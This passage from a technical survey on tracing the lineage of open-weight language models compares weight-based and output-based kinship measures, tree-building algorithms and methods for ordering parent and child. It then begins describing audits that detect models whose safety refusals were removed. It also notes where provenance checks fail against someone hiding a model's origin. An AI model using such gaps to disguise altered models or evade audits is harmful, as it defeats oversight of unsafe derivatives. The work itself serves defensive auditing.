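Lambert and Brand reasonably left out repackaged models, since a small, popular model can have many copies that would inflate the count of fine-tunes. But these copies are very important for estimating how many people can easily run an altered model. Longpre and colleagues found that three organizations that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the most recent year.

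## Measuring kinship from weights and from outputs

When a model's declared parent is missing or wrong, researchers can look for the real one by comparing either the models' weights or the text the models produce. In November 2026 Ritch compared both on the same sets of models, using a new distance between weights called Spanner and an older distance between outputs called PhyloLM. The two distances mostly agree about fine-tunes and merges, but disagree about distilled models and about unrelated models from the same company.

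### Why subtracting weights often fails

The simplest comparison is to subtract one model's weights from the other's, which works well within a family of models whose weights all have the same shape. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) could better predict which images a model had been fine-tuned on when they first subtracted the weights of the family's root model from its weights.

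Subtraction requires every weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other. A model with 1.7 billion weights has smaller matrices than one with 4 billion, so most weights have no counterpart. If someone deletes a few layers, the copy's tenth layer may be the original's fourteenth. Different tokenizers cause a similar problem. A tokenizer splits text into short pieces called tokens, and the model stores one row of numbers, an embedding, for each token, so row 500 may stand for "cat" in one model and a comma in the other.

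Even two models of the same shape can have different weights but behave identically. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first with an input weight of 5 and an output weight of 2, and the second with 1 and 7. The layer adds up the neurons' outputs, so swapping the neurons along with their weights doesn't change the model's behaviour. But if we subtract the new weights from the original ones, each input weight differs by 4 and each output weight by 5.

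Rotation can also change nearly all of a model's weights without changing its outputs. A model passes information between layers as a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, which are coordinates in a space with that many dimensions. Someone can rotate the axes of this space and adjust every matrix to match.

Earlier methods dealt with some of these problems. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the direction of a model's weights, treated as one long vector, hardly changes during later training but changes a lot when the weights are reordered or rotated. It identified three combinations of matrices that stay the same under both operations. A developer can turn these into a picture and publish it as a fingerprint without revealing the weights. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) matches up the columns of two models' embeddings to undo any reordering. It then compares their attention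 matrices, which control how a model relates one token to another, using a measure that rotation does not affect.

### How Spanner compares two models

Spanner first removes differences in scale. Before each layer, the model multiplies every coordinate by a factor learned in training. A factor of 2 followed by a weight of 3 has the same effect as a factor of 1 followed by a weight of 6. Spanner multiplies the factors into the next matrix, so both versions come out as 6.

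The program then combines the matrices in each layer into quantities that don't depend on the order of the neurons. To get one of these, it multiplies each neuron's input weights by its output weights and adds up the results. In the two-neuron example the sum is 5 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 17, whichever neuron comes first. In a real model each neuron has many input and output weights, so the sum is a matrix. Spanner computes three such matrices for the neurons in each layer and two for the layer's attention part.

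These matrices still depend on the choice of axes, so Spanner expresses them in terms of tokens. Let F be one of the matrices, E the embeddings of the tokens that all the compared models share, and U the matching rows that a model uses to turn its final coordinates into predictions. Spanner computes E F Uᵀ, or a version with E or U on both sides. If someone rotates the axes by a matrix O, then E becomes EO, U becomes UO and F becomes OᵀFO. The product is then

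E O Oᵀ F O Oᵀ Uᵀ = E F Uᵀ,

because a rotation followed by its reverse cancels out. The result is a table with one row and one column for each shared token, so its size no longer depends on the size of the model. In most of the experiments the models shared 24,554 tokens, which makes about 600 million entries per table. Spanner compresses each table to 16,384 numbers in a way that nearly preserves the comparisons.

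Each layer now has two lists of numbers, one for its attention part and one for its neurons. Spanner compares the spaces these lists span rather than matching the lists one by one. The span of a set of lists is everything that can be made by adding multiples of them together. For example, two arrows on a tabletop that are not parallel span the whole tabletop. Repeating or reordering layers doesn't change the span.

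Finally, Spanner calculates an angle, D, between the two models' spaces:

cos D = overlap ÷ √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of dimensions in the two spaces, and the overlap is the number of dimensions they share, counting directions that are close as partly shared. The distance is 0 for two models with the same span and π/2, or about 1.571, for two with no overlap, since the cosine is then 0.

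Ritch checked the formula by deleting 4 of the 28 layers from a small Qwen model. The other 24 layers were unchanged, so the smaller model's space lies entirely inside the original's. With two lists per layer, the spaces have 56 and 48 dimensions and overlap in 48. The cosine should therefore be 48 ÷ √(56 × 48), or 0.926, and the distance should be 0.388. Ritch measured 0.3876, as predicted. Duplicating eight layers produced a distance of 0.0000004, which is zero apart from rounding. These checks confirm that the program calculates the distance correctly, but they don't test whether it can find models that are actually related.

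Separate changes to a model usually point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the squares of their distances roughly add up. For example, a change of 0.3 followed by an independent change of 0.4 puts a model about 0.5 from where it started, because 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. This is why Ritch uses D², the squared distance, to build family trees.

### Comparing what models write

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics. Biologists measure how closely two populations are related by comparing how common each variant of a gene is in both. In PhyloLM, the models are the populations, the prompts are the genes, and the first few characters of a response are the variant.

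The prompts are lines of mathematical text or code, cut off between the 20th and the 100th character. A prompt that every model completes the same way doesn't help tell them apart. Yax and colleagues give the example "May the force be with", which practically any model will follow with "you". They settled on 128 prompts and 32 completions of each, or 4,096 short queries per model. To compare models with different tokenizers, they look only at the first four characters of each completion, so "Biden" counts as the same answer whether a model produces it as one token or as "Bi" and "den".

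For each prompt, the program estimates how likely each model is to give each answer. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for the same answer and adds up the products over all answers and prompts. Dividing this sum by a term that makes the result 1 for identical models gives the similarity, and the distance is the negative natural logarithm of the similarity. Suppose one model continues a single prompt with "then" in 24 of 32 tries and "thus" in 8, while another model does the reverse. The sum of products is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The divisor is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the similarity is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51.

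This approach also works on models available only through a website or an API, and Yax and colleagues included 45 of those along with 111 open ones. However, companies often add hidden text to a user's prompt, which makes the comparison less reliable.

*LLM DNA* (2025) criticizes PhyloLM for relying on the very beginning of each response. Its method instead collects full answers to 600 benchmark questions, uses a separate model to turn their meaning into numbers, and compresses these into a short list for each model. The paper reports undocumented relationships among 305 models, but similar answers alone can't confirm that one model descends from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether two models' outputs agree more than chance would explain, using a statistical test that returns a p-value. In a large set of pairs, the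 test found about 80% of the related pairs, and more than 90% of the pairs it flagged were related.

### Building a tree from distances

Yax and colleagues, like Ritch, turn distances into trees with neighbor joining, an algorithm that the biologists Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei published in 1987. Its only input is the distance between each pair of models, and it joins two branches at a time until the tree is complete.

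Starting with the closest pair can produce the wrong lineage when some models have changed more than others. Suppose models 1 and 2 are fine-tunes of one chat model, and models 3 and 4 are fine-tunes of another version of it. The two parents are 1 unit apart, and nobody has a copy of either. Models 1 and 3 are each 1 unit from their parents, while models 2 and 4 had much more training and are 4 units from theirs. Models 1 and 3 are the closest pair, at 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 units, even though they have different parents.

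Neighbor joining corrects for this by accounting for how far each model is from all the others. With n models, a pair's score is (n − 2) times the distance between the two models, minus both models' total distances to all the others. These totals are 14 each for models 1 and 3, and 20 each for models 2 and 4.

| Pair | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 10 − 14 − 20 = −24 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 6 − 14 − 14 = −22 |
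| 1 and 4 | 6 | 12 − 14 − 20 = −22 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 12 − 20 − 14 = −22 |
| 2 and 4 | 9 | 18 − 20 − 20 = −22 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 10 − 14 − 20 = −24 |

The algorithm joins the pair with the lowest score. The two true sibling pairs are tied, and either choice leads to the same tree. Joining models 1 and 2 adds a new point for their missing parent. Model 1's distance to that point is [5 + (14 − 20)/2]/2 = 1, so model 2's is 5 − 1 = 4. The new point's distance to model 3 is (3 + 6 − 5)/2 = 2, and its distance to model 4 is (6 + 9 − 5)/2 = 5. The three remaining points can be connected in only one way, which gives the remaining branches their correct lengths of 1, 4 and 1.

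Neighbor joining always finds the right tree if the distances add up exactly along its branches, but real distances rarely do. AI models also break two assumptions that are usually safe in biology. The first is that ancestors are no longer around. AI models' ancestors often are, and neighbor joining still puts every model at the tip of a branch. Yax and colleagues point out that it places Mistral 7B at a tip even though other models in their data descend directly from it. The second assumption is that lineages split but never join. A merged model has two parents, and a tree can show only one.

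Yax and colleagues first tried their method on five documented descendants of Mistral 7B, none of which was an ancestor of another. They recovered the true tree with the mathematical prompts, but with the code prompts they got the right branches and the wrong root. Neighbor joining produces a tree without a root, so someone has to choose one afterwards.

### How well the methods find known relatives

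Ritch assembled 117 models from 34 lineages whose makers had documented their descent, and tested how well Spanner and PhyloLM could tell 83 parent-child pairs from 2,625 pairs of unrelated models from different companies. Spanner's AUROC, the chance of ranking a random true pair above a random unrelated one, was 0.9994, against 0.912 for PhyloLM. When each method wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, Spanner found 98.8% of the true pairs and PhyloLM found 66.3%.

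The trees built from the two sets of distances also differed. Ritch counted a family as recovered if a single branch separated a model and all its documented descendants from everything else. Neighbor joining recovered 35 of 49 families from Spanner's distances and 20 from PhyloLM's. NeighborNet, a related algorithm that allows groups to overlap, recovered 40 from Spanner's distances and 19 from PhyloLM's.

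PhyloLM did about as well as Spanner on one test, placing the middle model of a three-generation line between the other two in 82.7% of 52 cases, against 80.8% for Spanner. Spanner scored higher on all five ordering tests that Ritch ran on models from PhyloLM's published set, but the margins of error overlapped. Spanner's advantage is therefore clearest in detecting whether two models are related. But 87 of the 117 models in that comparison were Qwen models, and most of the models in the study were small.

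AWM outperformed Spanner and HuRef on the 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs that Zeng, Chen and colleagues had assembled to test it. AWM made no mistakes, while Spanner had an AUROC of 0.991 and HuRef had 0.957. HuRef did worst on models that had undergone a lot of further pretraining, detecting only half of them at the 1% threshold.

Spanner missed two of the related pairs, but one of those may not be a mistake. The benchmark's description lists Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, while the model's card lists a different parent. Ritch believes the benchmark is wrong.

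### Why descent and resemblance are separate facts

*Stemma* (2026), a paper on another output-based test, defines two models as related only if they are the same model or are linked by derivation; similar training or performance is not enough. In practice, output-based tests have trouble distinguishing derivation from similarity, as Ritch's median distances show. The two methods use different scales, so each number should be compared with the last row of its own column.

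| Relationship | Spanner | PhyloLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and its parent | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merge and one of its parents | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Distilled model and the model it was trained from | 0.478 | 0.523 |
| Distilled model and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Model before and after continued pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Unrelated models from the same company | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different companies | 1.568 | 1.159 |

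A developer who distills a model often starts with an existing model's weights and trains it on a stronger model's answers. The resulting student descends from the first model and imitates the second, its teacher. Spanner correctly identifies the student's ancestor but places the teacher as far away as an unrelated model. PhyloLM places the teacher somewhat closer than an unrelated model, but this is weak evidence that it can detect distillation. There were only seven teacher-student pairs, and the teachers' median distance to the students' starting models, before any training on the teachers' answers, was even smaller (0.796) than their median distance to the students.

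The evidence on models from the same company is much stronger, with 3,807 pairs. PhyloLM places them closer together than models from different companies, while Spanner shows no difference. A company may reuse its training data and methods for a new model without reusing any weights.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found evidence that shared training data can make two models' outputs strongly resemble each other, even when the models share no weights. They asked 32 models to continue 250 short factual prompts and measured how much their 20 most likely next tokens overlapped. The average overlap was 0.48 for models trained on identical data without shared weights, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents, and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. The first two groups had only three pairs each, but separately trained models from other organizations that had used the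 same data also scored high.

TokenPrint was better at identifying close relatives than the exact parent. For each of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it ranked the model it had started from among the top two of 33 candidates, but ranked that parent first only once. In two cases it ranked the parent's chat version above the parent itself. This is a serious error when tracing refusals, because a chat version has usually learned to refuse and its base model may not have.

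Comparing internal activity can also make independently trained models look related. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues ran REEF, one such method, it gave Llama 2 13B and OpenLLaMA 13B a similarity of 96 out of 100, although different groups had trained them from scratch.

For altered models, we need to know both which model they descend from and which they behave like. Suppose someone takes a model that refuses harmful requests and trains it on the answers of B, the altered model from the earlier example, until it stops refusing. The new model behaves like B but inherits none of its weights, so the lineage graph should show a separate loss of refusals. Someone else might take B and train it to refuse again. That model would descend from B and have similar weights, but it would not behave like B.

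The size of a weight distance also does not show what has changed. In Ritch's tests, 100 steps of fine-tuning moved a model by 0.018, whereas storing it at 4 bits per weight moved it by 0.258. A short fine-tune could end a model's refusals while changing its weights much less than ordinary quantization does. Ritch leaves open at what distance a model's safeguards stop working, and there may be no single threshold.

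### Checking the parents that uploaders declare

Ritch also used Spanner on a wider set of 231 models from the Hub, including versions by independent developers, and checked 101 declared parents. Two models were as far from their declared parents as the scale allows. One was listed as derived from Google's Gemma 2 and the other from Meta's Llama 3.2. Going by its name, the second model is half the size of its declared parent, so its maker must have cut or rebuilt it, which could have hidden a real relationship.

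Eleven other models were related to the declared parent but closer to a different model. The clearest cases were eight versions from one training project. Their records listed Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, as their parent, but their distance to it was 0.287, compared with 0.003 to 0.004 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model from before chat training. Because the models have the same shape, their weights can also be subtracted, and this too showed that the base model was closer. The versions' weights typically differed by about 9.5% from the chat model's and by 0.09% from the base model's.

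An error like this could mislead someone tracing refusals. If one of the eight models answered harmful requests, its record would suggest that fine-tuning had removed the chat model's refusals, even if its real parent was the base model, which had few or none to remove. Ritch didn't test whether any of the models refuse.

In two of the remaining three cases, the declared parent and the closest match were both near relatives. The third case was a pruned model, one with part of its weights removed. Its Spanner distances to the two candidates were nearly equal, at 1.056 and 1.034, but its remaining weights differed by 9.7% from the declared parent's and by only 0.1% from the other candidate's. Spanner can therefore narrow down the candidates, and a direct comparison of matching weights may then identify the parent.

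Ritch does not call any of these records false, since the results only failed to confirm them. The 101 records were not a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how common wrong parents are across the Hub. None of this work depended on a declared parent, so the same search could suggest one for a model whose record is blank.

Ritch estimates that using Spanner to compare 1,000 models of eight billion weights each would take about 17 hours, excluding download time, and cost $30 on a rented machine. AWM would take 86 days and cost $3,704, while PhyloLM would cost about $21. AWM is slower than Spanner because it spends several seconds on each of the 499,500 pairs, whereas Spanner processes each model once and then compares the compressed versions in milliseconds.

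Downloading may be the harder part, since a thousand models of this size fill about 16 terabytes. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of models. The roughly 442,000 text-generation models on the Hub make about 98 billion pairs, and comparing them all would take one machine three years at a millisecond each. Comparing each new model with one or two members of each known family first would be more practical.

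### Where a weight distance fails

Spanner's distances stop being informative near the top of the scale. Ritch measured this on Pythia-410M, whose developers published intermediate checkpoints from two training runs. The runs began with identical weights and used almost the same text. The distance between them was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, when they were almost as far apart as two unrelated models. Enough further training can likewise erase a derivative's measurable connection to its parent, as it nearly did for several of the models with continued pretraining.

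A value slightly below the maximum doesn't prove that two models are related either. Spanner's compression makes unrelated models overlap a little by chance, and separately trained models can overlap weakly even without compression.

Pruning increases the distance Spanner measures even without much retraining, because removing part of every layer changes all the quantities it compares. Three models narrowed in this way had a median distance of 1.056 from their originals. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training the result by distillation. This was the only one of 83 parent-child pairs that Spanner missed at the 1% threshold. PhyloLM found such pairs fairly close, with a median of 0.441. Replacing only a model's embeddings also has a large effect. When Ritch put the chat version's embeddings into Qwen3-1.7B-Base without changing its layers, the distance rose to 0.199.

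Quantization could make it hard to tell an altered model from its parent. Suppose an altered model is at a distance of 0.018 from its parent, as after a short fine-tune, and someone publishes a 4-bit copy of it. If the squares of the distances add up, the copy is 0.2580 from the altered model and 0.2586 from the parent. A researcher would need measurements accurate to the fourth decimal place to choose between them. Quantizing both candidates the same way before comparing them might give a clearer answer.

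Adding models can also change the comparison, because Spanner uses only tokens that all the models share. A new tokenizer can shrink that set, and every model then needs processing again. The smaller set may not reduce accuracy much, since Spanner's accuracy hardly fell when Ritch used just 64 shared tokens.

Spanner's distance, like other distances between weights, can't show which of two models came first. The audit's "closest match" is therefore the nearest relative, which could be a parent, sibling or child.

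Ritch also didn't test Spanner against anyone trying to hide a model's origin, and acknowledges that an attacker might succeed. Other methods have similar gaps. The test in *Stemma*, for example, assumes that a model's provider may know how the method works but not which prompts it will use. Most people who fine-tune, merge or quantize a model have no reason to disguise it, and for their models a large distance is fairly good evidence that two models share no recent ancestor, but it is weaker evidence when the uploader has something to hide.

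## Deciding which of two related models came first

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so researchers need other evidence to decide which model came first. Suppose model R refuses harmful requests and a related model B answers them. If B was derived from R, someone removed the refusals, but if R was derived from B, someone trained the model to refuse.

A repository's upload date shows only that the weights existed by then, not when someone made them, so it can't reliably settle which model came first. Suppose R appears in March, B in May and the merge M in June. B's uploader deletes it in July, and someone who kept a copy uploads it again in August. Going by the dates, B is now the newest of the three and could be a descendant of M. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) lists third-party re-uploads among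 the ways a lineage record can unintentionally go wrong.

### Scoring each model separately

One approach uses a number that always moves in the same direction during training. *Neural Phylogeny* (Yu and Wang, 2025) proposed the norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Its analysis of a simplified, very wide network shows the norm growing as training continues, so the parent should be the model with the smaller norm. Yu and Wang tested this rule on 366 Stable Diffusion image generators and 95 Llama language models from the Hub. The rule was right for 95% to 97% of the Stable Diffusion pairs and 88.57% of the Llama 2 pairs, but only 58.01% of the Llama 3 pairs, where guessing would be right about half the time. A detector trained on known pairs reached 80% on Llama 3.

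The norm rule could also give the wrong order for some direct edits. Removing a component from a matrix reduces its norm, so the edited copy would look like the parent.

MoTHer, the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), uses a different number, the kurtosis of a model's weights. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread in the weights comes from a few extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Four weights of 1 and four of −1 have a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 1. Six weights of 0, one of 2 and one of −2 also have a variance of 1, but their kurtosis is 4. The researchers found that kurtosis rises while a model learns general abilities and falls while it specializes, so a fine-tuned model should have a lower kurtosis than its parent. The rule reverses if the later model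 came from more general training, so the user has to know which stage of training produced each model.

MoTHer then builds a whole tree at once. It scores every possible arrow by the distance between the two models, plus a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance if the arrow runs against the direction indicated by kurtosis. An algorithm then finds the set of arrows with the lowest total score that gives every model except the root exactly one parent. Suppose R and A are 2 units apart, A and C are 2 apart, and R and C are 4 apart, with kurtosis falling from R to A to C. The average distance is 2.67, so the penalty is 0.8. The algorithm returns the chain from R through A to C, which has the lowest total, 4. Making both A and C children of R would total 6, and the reversed chain would total 5.6.

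MoTHer correctly identified 94% of the links, including their direction, among image-recognition models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In a tree with five generations, it identified 79%. It also recovered all but one link among five official versions of Stable Diffusion, after the researchers reversed the kurtosis rule because each version was more general than the last. They left merges for later work.

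### A third relative as witness

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) compares two models from the position of each, with a third member of the family as a witness. This method does not need a number that always rises or falls.

Separate fine-tunes usually change a model in nearly perpendicular directions, so the directions from a parent to two of its children form close to a right angle. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child form a smaller angle, because both at least partly reverse the change that produced the first child. To decide which of two models is the parent, the rule is to measure the angle at each between the directions to the other model and to another child of the same parent, then choose the model with the wider angle.

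To see when this works, write the parent's weights as p, and let the two children be p + u and p + v. Here u and v are the updates, the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. The child in question is p + u, and p + v is the witness. Two quantities describe the situation:

- ρ (rho) is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they point the same way.
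- λ (lambda) is the length of the child's update divided by the length of the witness's update.

The score at each model is the cosine of the angle between its directions to the other two. At the parent, those directions are u and v, so the score is simply ρ. At the child, the direction to the parent is −u and the direction to the witness is v − u. Multiplying these together gives |u|² − u·v, which equals |u||v|(λ − ρ). Their lengths are |u| and |v|√(λ² + 1 − 2λρ). Dividing the product by the two lengths gives

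child's score = (λ − ρ) ÷ √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

If the updates are equally long and ρ is 0.1, the parent's score is 0.10 and the child's is 0.9 ÷ √1.8, or 0.67. The parent has the lower score, as it should.

The rule is correct whenever the child's score is above ρ. This is always true when ρ is negative. Otherwise, squaring both sides and collecting terms turns the condition into λ(1 − ρ²)(λ − 2ρ) > 0, which holds exactly when ρ < λ/2.

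In any triangle, the wider angle is opposite the longer side, so the parent has the wider angle exactly when the witness is closer to the parent than to the child. Comparing two models' distances to a third can therefore sometimes show which came first, even though the distance between them can't. Li and colleagues measure the angles separately in each matrix and average them, so that a few matrices with large changes don't dominate the result.

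### How well the witness rule worked

The main test covered 176 language models in 16 families, ranging from the 124-million-weight GPT-2 to models with eight billion weights. Each family had one root, leaving 160 descendants. Li and colleagues paired each descendant with its root and tried every other member of the family as the witness, which gave 1,542 decisions. The rule got 1,469 of them right, or 95.3%. Averaging over all the available witnesses raised the accuracy to 99.4%.

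A second version of the rule compares only the 16 strongest directions of change in each matrix. It was slightly less accurate with one witness but reached 100% accuracy when averaged over all the witnesses. To find a family's root, both versions score each model against every pair of its relatives and choose the model with the lowest average score. The table compares both versions with earlier methods on the same language models.

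| Method | Pairs with the right direction | Roots found |
|---|---|---|
| Witness rule, cosine | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Witness rule, 16 strongest directions | 93.5% | 100% |
| Smallest average distance to the rest of the family | – | 81.3% |
| Norm rule of Yu and Wang | 76.9% | 18.8% |
| MoTHer, by Horwitz and colleagues | 74.4% | 18.8% |

Most decisions easily met the formula's conditions. Half had a ρ below 0.0007, and the average score was 0.02 for parents and 0.55 for children.

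The rule can also help tell a parent and child from two siblings. A parent-child pair should have one low score and one high score, while two siblings should both have high scores because both have moved away from the parent. Telling these pairs apart was harder, with an AUROC of 0.898. It also requires a cut-off between low and high scores, which the researchers had to learn from other families.

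The correct answers came from the parents that uploaders declared, which are sometimes wrong. For example, the test counts two models in the Qwen3-8B family, OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT and OpenThinker-Agent-v1, as siblings. But their updates have a ρ of 0.9985, and their names suggest that the second is a further-trained version of the first. An error like this would affect the test for siblings, but not the direction between either model and the root, because the root came before both models either way.

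*Beyond QA Matching* (2026), a paper on finding a model's direct parent, relies on similar evidence, which it grades for each of its 22 known links. Fifteen have the top grade, which requires structured evidence such as an entry in the base_model field. Six rest on an explicit statement by the developer, and one on weaker evidence.

In every pair that Li and colleagues tested, the parent was also the declared root of its family. The 95.3% figure therefore measures how well the rule separates a root from its descendants. It is weaker evidence of how well the rule orders models further down, such as an altered fine-tune and a model made from it.

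### Small edits, copies and merges

All 160 descendants came from further training, so the rule's accuracy on direct edits has to be worked out from the formula. An edit may change a model much less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Suppose the edit is a twentieth as long as the witness's update, so λ is 0.05. The rule then works only if ρ is below 0.025. At a ρ of 0.01, the parent scores 0.010 and the child 0.040, so the rule identifies the parent correctly, but by a small margin. At a ρ of 0.03, the parent scores 0.030 and the child 0.020, so the rule mistakes the child for the parent.

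About a tenth of the decisions in the main test had a ρ above 0.025. If edits are similar in this respect, relying on a single witness would reverse the order for roughly one in ten edits of this size. The risk is probably higher if the witness is another altered model, because two people who remove refusals from the same parent may change its weights in similar ways. A better witness would be a model fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose whose weights are still close to the parent's. An edit may also leave many matrices unchanged. Those have no angle to measure, so the comparison has to use the ones that changed.

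The 73 mistakes in the main test fit this explanation. Many involved a descendant that had barely changed, including one whose witnesses had moved thousands of times as far as it had. Others involved near-identical siblings, such as three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose updates all had a ρ of almost exactly 1. Nearly half of the mistakes came from one family, SmolLM2-135M.

Even when the changes are large, the rule fails if the witness descends from the child. Suppose R is the parent of B, and someone fine-tunes B to make C, with the two steps equally long and at right angles. With C as the witness, the score is 0.71 at R and 0 at B, so B looks like the parent of R. A quantized copy of B would be an even worse witness, because its weights are almost the same as B's. Popular models often have many such copies, so a researcher who picks a witness at random from an altered model's relatives could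 easily choose one.

Li and colleagues have a separate method for chains like this, but it requires knowing the root. At each of the other models, they take the cosine of the angle between the direction to the root and the direction to every other model in the chain, then average the cosines. Later models have higher averages because more of the other models lie between them and the root. With three equal steps at right angles to one another, the averages would be 0, 0.35 and 0.70 for the first, second and third models after the root. The researchers made five chains of three successive fine-tunes, and ranking the models by their averages gave the right order for all five.

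Li and colleagues merged pairs of siblings and found that the rule placed the merge after the root in about 96% to 97% of decisions with one witness. They did not test whether the rule correctly orders a merge and its parents, and the geometry suggests that it would not. In the earlier example, M is the average of A and B. If A's and B's updates are equally long and unrelated, averaging them cancels part of the change, and M ends up closer to R than either parent is. An unrelated witness would then also be closer to M than to B, and the rule would make M the parent of B. Someone tracing refusals would conclude that B's maker had started from the merge, when B was the source of the change.

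Quantization can help or mislead, depending on which model is quantized. When Li and colleagues stored only the child at 8 bits, accuracy with one witness rose from 94.00% to 99.25% on five families. The rounding moves the child further from its parent, which makes it look more like a child. By the same reasoning, quantizing only the parent could make the parent look like the child, especially if the real child has changed little. Quantizing every model the same way avoids this imbalance. When the researchers did so in three families, the rule found every root, and with all the witnesses it got all 37 directions right.

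The method also assumes that someone has already identified the family. To check whether this is realistic, Li and colleagues ran the output-based test from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* on their models. It found 146 of the 160 true pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. The witness rule still found the root in all 22 trials where one model from the wrong family was added. If a family has only two known members, though, there is no witness and the rule cannot be used.

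### Recovering a tree from output probabilities

Some models are available only through a service that returns text and its probability. In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues published TRACE, a method that recovers a directed tree from those probabilities alone. It works because fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to the training answers, and the model's children inherit much of that increase.

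The researchers start with a list of tasks and example questions and answers for each. For every ordered pair of models, they calculate how much the average log-probability of the answers to each task changes from the first model to the second. If the first model is the parent of the second, this average should rise for the task used to make the child and stay about the same for the others. If the first is a grandparent, the average should rise for two tasks. If the first is a descendant of the second, the average should fall.

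The main version, TRACE-Edge, turns this pattern into a score by taking the largest rise and subtracting the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is bigger. Suppose a root is fine-tuned on mathematics to make A, and A is fine-tuned on translation to make C. From A to C, translation rises by 0.5 and mathematics stays the same, so the score is 0.5. From the root to C, mathematics rises by 0.6 and translation by 0.5, so the score is 0.1. From C to A, translation falls by 0.5, so the score is −0.5. The algorithm that MoTHer uses to find the tree with the lowest total weight can also find the tree with the highest total score. In this example, that tree makes A the parent of C.

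Another version, TRACE-Set, estimates which tasks each model's ancestors learned. It then looks for a parent whose list differs from the child's by one task.

Ogawa and colleagues tested both methods on 25 trees of seven or nine models that they had built from Llama and Qwen models. The table gives the share of models for which each method found the right parent.

| Method | With the original training examples | With new examples of the same tasks |
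|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Tree based on similar outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Making every model a child of the root | 31.7% | 31.7% |

The drop in the last column matters because outsiders rarely have the original examples, and the increase that a model inherits from its ancestors is much harder to detect without them. The sign of the change was right for 22 of 24 inherited tasks with the original examples, but only 11 of 24 with new ones.

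These results also depend on favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the correct root, knew every task, included every model in the tree and left out merges. When they had to estimate the root, TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell to 71.0% with the original examples and 47.5% with new ones. A deleted ancestor would break the assumption that no model is missing. A direct edit would also be a problem because it involves no training examples whose probability could rise.

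For open-weight models, the weights are usually a better source. In the same trees, a method based on weight distances found every link, although it also needed the root to determine their direction. TRACE is more useful for a company that wants to know which model a supplier is running behind an API.

### Checking a claimed parent

Sometimes a model has a declared parent, and the only question is whether the claim is true. Shang, Li and colleagues developed a test for this in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (January 2026). It is based on the idea that any knowledge a child has lost from its parent should show up in the difference between their weights.

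The test uses the weights to build a third model:

third model = parent's starting weights + parent − child.

For a parent fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, the starting weights are those of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ask the parent, the child and the third model the same 300 questions, collect five answers to each, and convert the answers into lists of numbers. A small network, trained on pairs whose relationship is already known, then combines the child's list with the third model's. If the claim is true, the result should closely match the parent's list.

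In families of image classifiers, the similarity score was typically 0.83 to 0.88 for a true parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. For language models from the Hub, the test detected 97% of related pairs in the Llama 3.1 8B family and 99% in a Qwen2.5 family. It wrongly classified 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs as related, respectively. Both collections were small, with 27 Llama derivatives and 51 Qwen derivatives.

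Shang and colleagues also tested whether the method could reject a close relative, such as a grandparent, presented as the parent. In the Llama 3 family, its AUROC was 0.977. The test could expose a copied model card that names the original model instead of the altered one, but it requires the claimed parent's weights and starting weights. It also cannot identify the real parent unless it is among the candidates.

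## Testing whether a derivative has lost its refusals

Even when the lineage is known, researchers still have to test the models to find where refusals disappear, because labels are poor evidence. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tested 71 models that had supposedly been altered to remove refusals and found that 14 still refused. Conversely, in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered 95% of a set of harmful requests, even though it is an official chat model.

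Hurtado's audit, published in July 2026, looks for signs of safety removal in a model's internal activity and weights. It uses the more obvious test, asking the model harmful questions and judging its answers, only to check the results.

### What the audit measures

The audit compares the model under test with a trusted reference, such as the official model it was made from. It takes two measurements.

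The activation gap shows how far the model still separates harmful from harmless requests internally. Hurtado gave the reference 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one that starts with the same verb, and recorded its activations (the numbers it passes from layer to layer) at the last token of each prompt. In each layer, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction. The audit measures how far apart the two averages are along that direction in both models, takes the mean over the middle third of the layers, and divides:

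activation gap = separation in the tested model ÷ separation in the reference.

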